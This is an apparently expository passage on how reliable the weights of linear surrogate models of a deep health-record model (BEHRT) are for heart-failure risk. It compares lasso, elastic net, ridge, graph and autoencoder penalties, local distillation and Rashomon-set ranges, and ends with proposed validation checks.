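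They could correct the logistic regression by setting asthma's weight to zero or making it positive. This is an advantage of readable models, but correlated inputs make such repairs less reliable. The pneumonia data also included wheezing, whose weight might reflect part of asthma's apparent benefit. Finding every weight that needed changing would be much harder with 1,898 events, including several kinds of asthma drug.

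### How much does agreement with cardiology prove?

Li and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses and, despite their paper's title, don't claim to have found causes. They write that the negative associations need confirmation in other studies or clinical trials. They also report that most of the diseases with the strongest positive associations appear to be established risk factors for heart failure, which they take as support for the method.

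The map's agreement with known risk factors is some evidence for it, since there would be good reason to distrust it if angina or atrial fibrillation had come out as protective. But this is a fairly easy test to pass. The researchers classified 977 diseases, 61% of them as positive associations, so random labels in those proportions would also be right about most known risk factors. The best-known factors also tend to be common and strongly linked to heart failure, so comparing patients with and without each disease would probably find them too. The study doesn't include that comparison or a count of the known risk factors the map got right.

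Expert opinion is a weak check. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation because it is unfamiliar, or adjust their beliefs to fit a wrong one. In the heart-failure study, the map did not support a link between asthma and heart failure. The researchers treated this as a question for further research, and the unexpected result for periods as a possible discovery. No result could count against the method if matches support it and mismatches are potential findings.

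For a more demanding test, researchers could list in advance established risk factors for heart failure and, separately, diseases with no known link to it. They could then count how many diseases the weights assign to the correct list, and do the same for a simple table of heart-failure rates by disease, age and sex. If the table did just as well, the weights' agreement with cardiology would be no reason to prefer them over the table.

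## Which methods give weights that are safer to read?

A combined weight for a group of codes that occur together is usually safer to read than a separate weight for each code. Changing the penalty helps less, because each penalty divides weight within such a group by its own rule, regardless of what the deep model does. If the patients' records contain little information about how to divide the weight, no method that relies only on those records can recover the division, but some methods can show how uncertain it is.

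### What lasso and elastic net do to a correlated pair

Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, and elastic net adds the L2 penalty as well. Take two standardized inputs with correlation $r$, whose covariances with the target are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose training minimizes the average squared error plus $2\lambda(|c_1|+|c_2|) + k(c_1^2+c_2^2)$. As long as both weights are positive, the solution is

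$$c_1+c_2=\frac{a_1+a_2-2\lambda}{1+r+k}, \qquad c_1-c_2=\frac{a_1-a_2}{1-r+k}$$

Lasso has $k = 0$. Its penalty lowers the sum of the weights but does not change their difference, so noise in $a_1-a_2$ still has a big effect. When the difference between the weights is larger than their sum, lasso drops the input with the smaller weight by setting that weight to zero. Elastic net reduces the difference because it has $k$ in the divisor.

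The table compares the methods at $r=0.94$, with $\lambda=0.1$ for lasso and elastic net and $k=0.1$ for elastic net and ridge. The middle column assumes 100 patients, a noise variance of 1 and a correct weight of 0.2 for each input. The last column assumes unlimited, noise-free data from a teacher that uses only the first input, with a weight of 1.

| Method | Samples in which it drops one of two equally relevant inputs | Weights when the teacher uses only the first input |
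|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 61% | 0.90 and 0 |
| Elastic net | 23% | 0.61 and 0.24 |
| Ridge | Never | 0.66 and 0.29 |

Lasso is the most accurate of the three when the teacher uses only one of the two inputs. When both matter equally, lasso often gives one of them no weight, and which one it drops depends on chance. A reader can't tell from the fitted weights alone whether the teacher uses one input or both.

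### Penalties compared on five American databases

The largest comparison on health records measured how well models predict. In *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data*, Fridgeirsson, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied people starting treatment for depression, using five American databases of insurance claims and health records. In each database, they fitted eight variants of penalized logistic regression to predict 21 outcomes over the following year, including stroke, fractures and insomnia. They tested each of the resulting 840 models on the other four databases.

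Lasso and elastic net had the best AUROC, both on new patients from the same database and on the other databases. The average gap between the best and worst methods was 2.8 percentage points. Calibration differed by only about 0.001.

The models differed far more in size. Ridge kept every input, an average of 4,013 weights per model. Broken adaptive ridge and iterative hard thresholding, which approximate a search for the best small set of inputs, kept averages of 17 and 13. A doctor can read 13 weights, but each may also represent correlated events that the method left out. Fridgeirsson and colleagues warn that lasso tends to pick one member of a correlated group at random, and that accompanying illnesses and redundant codes make such groups common in health records. They didn't test how often each method would choose the same events again.

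They also limited each training set to 3,000 patients with the outcome, because adding more patients had not improved prediction in earlier work. Separating two correlated codes may require more patients than prediction does. The heart-failure study had about 39,000 patients with the outcome in its training set.

### Penalties that use relations between codes

Two studies from an Australian hospital tried to stabilize weights by using what is known about the codes. Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2014), in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records*, predicted when heart-failure patients would return to hospital. They linked two inputs if their codes began with the same characters or if they recorded related events in different periods. To the lasso penalty they added

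$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(w_i-w_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for linked inputs and 0 for others, and $\beta$ sets the strength. This graph penalty pulls linked weights towards each other. Unlike an L2 penalty, it doesn't pull their sum towards zero.

The model kept 94 of 3,338 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.64 on 317 later patients. To measure stability, the researchers retrained it on resampled patients and compared the lists of top inputs using the Jaccard index and the consistency index. The Jaccard index is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 90 that share 60 score 0.5. The consistency index corrects for chance overlap and would be 0.66 for the same lists. The graph penalty improved both measures for lists of every length the researchers tried, though they show the improvement only in plots.

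Codes that occur together do not always begin with the same characters. Of the 19 most strongly associated pairs in the heart-failure study, only two are diagnoses from the same ICD-10 category, one for sickle-cell anaemia and one for cancer of the oesophagus. The two thrush codes start with different letters, and a link based on shared characters would never connect a disease with its drug. The penalty can also pull together the weights of two related diagnoses that the deep model treats differently.

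In the group's next study, *Stabilizing Linear Prediction Models using Autoencoder*, Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2016) learned the relations from the data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They built every event's weight from the autoencoder's compression weights and a short list of other numbers (20 in the best version), so events that the autoencoder compressed in similar ways got similar weights. They trained each model on 500 resampled sets of heart-failure admissions and divided each weight's average by its standard deviation. The table shows how many of each model's top 50 weights were clearly different from zero by this measure.

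| Method | Inputs kept | Top 50 weights clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 550 | 3 |
| Elastic net | 753 | 21 |
| Lasso with graph penalty | 699 | 24 |
| Lasso with autoencoder | 513 | 50 |
| Lasso with autoencoder and graph penalty | 503 | 50 |
| The same, with diabetes patients added to the autoencoder's data | 412 | 50 |

The lasso result is a strong reason not to rely on the weights of a single lasso model. The autoencoder's perfect result is harder to interpret, because forcing hundreds of weights to depend on 20 numbers would make them steadier whether or not they were right. Prediction also did not improve (the best AUROC was 0.65). The last model in the table was less sparse than it looks. The paper reports that it kept 12.3% of all 3,338 inputs, but it had only 558 to choose from and kept 74% of those.

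### Why ridge always passes a selection test

Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, compared the same penalties on a well-known set of breast-tumour measurements. They refitted each model to 1,000 resampled datasets and called a measurement stable if it had a nonzero weight in at least 70% of the refits. All 30 measurements were stable with ridge, 22 with elastic net and nine with lasso. All three methods had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test set.

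Ridge gets a perfect score automatically because it practically never sets a weight to exactly zero. It would get that score even if half the weights changed sign from one resample to the next. Lasso scores low partly because it keeps fewer inputs, and an input it drops in every resample doesn't count as stable, even though that result is perfectly consistent.

The lists of stable measurements are more informative than the counts. Elastic net's list includes the largest radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, which all measure size. Lasso's list includes the radius but not the other two. Someone reading the lasso model might conclude that area doesn't matter, although radius largely determines it. When listing weights, it is better to report how much each one varies between resamples and how often its sign changes.

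### One weight for a group

If we combine the weights of correlated codes, we don't have to divide credit between them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 have both a diagnosis and its usual drug, three have only the diagnosis and one has only the drug. The teacher adds 0.8 to the log-odds when both codes are present. A linear student gives the drug a weight of 0.60 and the diagnosis 0.20, which sum to the same 0.8.

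Raising the teacher's output by 0.8 for the one patient who has only the drug changes the weights to 0.80 for the drug and 0 for the diagnosis. Lowering it by 0.8 instead changes them to 0.39 and 0.40. Their sum stays between 0.79 and 0.80 because it depends mainly on the 100 patients with both codes and the 896 with neither.

Researchers can estimate the standard error of the sum of the two weights by adding the weights within each resampled fit and measuring how much the sums vary. The separate standard errors are not enough to calculate it, because the errors in the two weights partly cancel.

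When two codes record the same illness, as with thrush, it makes sense to merge them before training. When one input is a disease and the other is its drug, it is better to keep both and report the sum of their weights, labelled as applying to patients who have both. If a disease adds 0.5 and its treatment subtracts 0.3, the sum of 0.2 is correct for treated patients and too low for untreated ones. When the association is weaker, as between type 2 diabetes and diabetes drugs (a Cramér's V of 0.63), the separate weights may be precise enough to report next to the sum.

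Standard classifications offer ready-made groups. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) reduced diagnoses and drugs to 388 categories, such as ischaemic heart disease and beta blockers. This removes much of the redundancy between similar diagnoses but not the correlation between a disease and its treatment. In the paper's heart attack model, the two leading contributors were ischaemic heart disease and beta blockers, which doctors often prescribe for that disease. Groups should therefore also reflect which codes occur together. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the weights, so that they can't pick whichever grouping gives the result they expect.

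### A separate linear model for each patient

Grouping doesn't help when the deep model treats the same event differently in different patients. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, deal with this by fitting a new linear model for each case, guided by an accurate teacher:

1. Divide the cross-validated squared error of an ordinary penalized linear model by that of the teacher, and call the ratio $\mu$. If it is 1 or less, the teacher offers no advantage, so use the ordinary linear model for every case.
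2. Weight each training case by how close its prediction from the teacher is to the prediction for the new case. With $\phi$ as the teacher's prediction, $x^*$ as the new case and $\sigma_\phi^2$ as the variance of the teacher's predictions, the weights are

$$S_j \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\phi(x_j)-\phi(x^*)\big)^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}\right), \qquad \sum_j S_j = 1$$

3. Fit a lasso or elastic net to the true outcomes of the weighted cases, plus one artificial observation that anchors the model to the teacher. This is the new case itself, with the teacher's prediction as its outcome. It has a weight of $\mu/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum_j S_j^2$ is the effective number of training cases.
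4. Add random noise to the fitting objective, refit the model many times (100 in their examples), and count how often each input keeps a nonzero weight.

They illustrate the method by predicting the fuel economy of cars from eight inputs. The teacher was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict from tabular data. On 157 test cars, the squared error was 10.81 for a single lasso model, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for the local models. The ratio $\mu$ was 2.03 and the median effective sample size was 141, so the artificial observation typically counted about as much as 40 average training cars.

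With the same teacher, the local lasso models predicted better than a single lasso model on all 17 benchmark datasets. They achieved a median of 94% of the teacher's improvement (range 72% to 104%). These datasets had 159 to 4,177 rows and at most 51 inputs, so they are very different from a medical record with 1,898 events.

Correlation between inputs is still a problem for the local weights. For one car with average fuel economy, the number of cylinders had a small positive coefficient, which would mean that extra cylinders save fuel. The car's weight had a large negative coefficient, and cars with more cylinders tend to be heavier. The number of cylinders had a nonzero coefficient in 75% of the refits, and Craig and colleagues flag it as uncertain. In a study of gene activity in breast tumours, the median local model used 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them appeared in more than 90%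 of refits.

Craig and colleagues prove a guarantee about these selection frequencies. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability, over the added noise, that input $j$ keeps a nonzero weight. If one training outcome changes from $y_i$ to $y_i'$, the probability changes by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{C}{s}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}+\frac{L}{n_{\text{eff}}^{1/4}}\right)|y_i-y_i'|$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the added noise, $L$ limits how much one training outcome can affect the teacher's prediction for the new case, and $C$ is a constant. More noise strengthens the guarantee but can make the predictions worse.

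The guarantee covers whether an input is selected, but not the size or sign of its weight, or whether the teacher uses it. It applies only to lasso, and it holds the similarity weights and penalty strength fixed, although a changed outcome could alter both. It also assumes the inputs are not nearly collinear among the cases that count most. In the proof, $C$ grows as the inputs get closer to collinear, so the guarantee is weakest where stability is hardest to achieve. With two standardized inputs, $C$ would be about four times as large at a correlation of 0.94 as with no correlation.

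Defining similarity by predicted risk also causes a problem for medical records, because two patients can have the same predicted risk for unrelated reasons, such as old age in one and kidney disease in the other. In simulations where the true effects were known, the local models recovered two varying effects fairly well, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.79 with the true values. The correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34 for a third effect, which depended on a difference between inputs that had little influence on the prediction by itself. The local models averaged over cases that had similar predictions but very different values of this effect.

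The local models also learn mostly from true outcomes, so their purpose is to replace the teacher with a transparent predictor rather than explain the teacher. The method would give each heart-failure patient their own weights. These could help explain a prediction for one patient, but a list of risk factors for the whole population would require grouping or averaging them.

### Ranges over equally good models

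Another option is to report how much a weight can vary among models that predict about equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls these models a Rashomon set. The set contains every model of a chosen type whose average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of a reference model.

Their own range is for a model's reliance on an input, not for its weight. Reliance is the model's loss after scrambling the input, divided by its normal loss. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the input, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They point out that the same approach works for other properties of a model. For the weight of a standardized input in a linear regression, the range has a simple formula:

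$$c_j \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon \times \text{VIF}_j}$$

Suppose the best weights are 0.2 and 0.2, the correlation is 0.94, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, which is a 1% increase in the average squared error if the noise variance is 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.49, while their sum stays between 0.30 and 0.50. These ranges show that the data constrain the sum much more tightly than the individual weights. Because the researcher chooses $\varepsilon$, the ranges don't narrow as the number of patients grows, so they avoid the false impression of precision that a huge dataset can give.

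Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult when events are rare. If 0.1% of patients have an event, its weight could change by 3.2 in either direction and add only 0.01 to the average squared error, even if the event were uncorrelated with every other input. The range of weights for almost every rare code would therefore include zero. Measuring the loss only among patients who have at least one code in the group would be more useful.

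The method can also help study a model that nobody can inspect. Fisher and colleagues fitted a broad class of models to scores from COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. They assumed that at least one accurate imitation relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score. For BEHRT, we would have to assume that at least one good linear student treats a pair of codes as BEHRT does. This assumes less than trusting the single best student does, but it could still be false because BEHRT isn't linear.

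*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) extends the idea to all the inputs at once. This matters for correlated codes because separate ranges don't show that one code's importance must fall when another's rises. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that importance measures calculated over a Rashomon set can be unstable, so researchers should also check the ranges on resampled patients.

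These ranges are practical to calculate for a purely linear student, but Fisher and colleagues describe calculating them for neural networks as an open problem. In the heart-failure student, the LSTM can compensate for changes in the linear weights, so the range for those weights could be very wide even if events were uncorrelated.

### Using a linear model from the start

If a linear model predicted as well as the deep one, hospitals could use it directly instead of a surrogate. In *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020) found that a linear model did nearly as well for 121,593 older Americans with private Medicare insurance. They compared a lasso logistic regression with their own transformer, SARD, and with a version of BEHRT that omitted patients' ages and often covered only about a year of records. The table gives the AUROC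 for predicting three events over six months.

| Model | Death | Surgery | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso logistic regression | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.731 |
| BEHRT | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.712 |
| SARD, first trained to imitate the linear model | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.743 |

Kodialam and colleagues first trained SARD to imitate the linear model, a step they call reverse distillation, and this improved all three results. The deep model then outperformed the linear model by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points, so using the linear model instead would have lowered performance only modestly in these data.

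This linear model was not very easy to read, though. It had a separate input for each code in each of five periods, all ending on the prediction date. A diagnosis from last week therefore counted in all five periods, which made the inputs for the same code strongly correlated. Each weight means little on its own, because the effect of a recent diagnosis is the sum of all five.

More recent results are mixed. Gao and colleagues compared simple counts of codes with CLMBR, a pretrained transformer, and with a pipeline in which one language model summarizes the record and another model classifies the summary. When they used each patient's earliest prediction, models using the counts had the best AUROC on five of eight tasks, the language models on three, and CLMBR on none. However, the count models were boosted trees and TabPFN, which don't produce one weight per event, and the language models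 were small (8 and 14 billion parameters).

*One Loss to Rule Them All* (February 2026) similarly notes that repeating a patient's last laboratory result had predicted the next one better than deep models of health records did. Its own deep model outperformed other such models at predicting diagnoses and the timing of events. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (November 2026) still includes a model based on code counts among its comparisons.

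Some evidence also favours deep models. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.923 for heart failure, compared with 0.779 for the best of its other models. Both are deep networks, and the higher-scoring one could use written notes as well as codes, so the gap doesn't show how much a linear model would lose on codes alone.

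Li and colleagues didn't publish a result for a plain logistic regression on their heart-failure data, so we don't know how much BEHRT gained over one. A directly trained linear model would have no teacher to misrepresent, so its fidelity wouldn't be in doubt. But the effects of correlated codes would still be hard to separate in its weights, and those weights wouldn't show what BEHRT uses.

### Checks for the heart-failure student

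The following checks would test the student's weights, starting with the cheapest. They require the original data and models, but no new methods.

1. Fit one logistic regression to the patients' outcomes and another to BEHRT's probabilities, with age as an input to both. If the first predicts about as well as BEHRT, the student is unnecessary for prediction. If the second matches BEHRT's log-odds poorly among patients at moderate or high risk, no single list of weights describes BEHRT well.
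2. Merge double-coded illnesses, calculate every event's VIF, and count how many patients have each code without its usual companions. A high VIF together with a very small count is a reason to report that event only as part of a group.
3. Train the student from ten random starting points. After correcting for any reversal of all the signs at once, see which weights change sign. Such a change means that the published sign depended on the training run. Then orthogonalise each student, so that its weights depend only on its predictions. Any remaining changes would show that the students' predictions themselves differ.
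4. Retrain the student on at least 30 resampled sets of patients, then repeat this with a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.374. A weight is unreliable if its sign changes between resamples or if its value depends heavily on the prior. If the sum for a group stays steady while the individual weights vary, only the sum should be reported.
5. Delete codes from BEHRT's input. Choose correlated pairs for which some real patients have only one of the codes, so that BEHRT has seen such records. For patients with both codes, delete each one separately and then both together, including all repeat entries, and record the change in BEHRT's log-odds. Compare these changes with the orthogonalised weights.

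The last check tests BEHRT most directly. If deleting a code with a large weight hardly changes BEHRT's prediction, but deleting its low-weight companion changes it a lot, the student has put the weight on the wrong code. If deleting either code alone has little effect but deleting both has a large one, BEHRT treats them as interchangeable, and only their combined weight can be interpreted. Running all five checks on the 598 diseases that Li and colleagues classed as associated with heart failure would show how many of those associations depend on how the student was trained.
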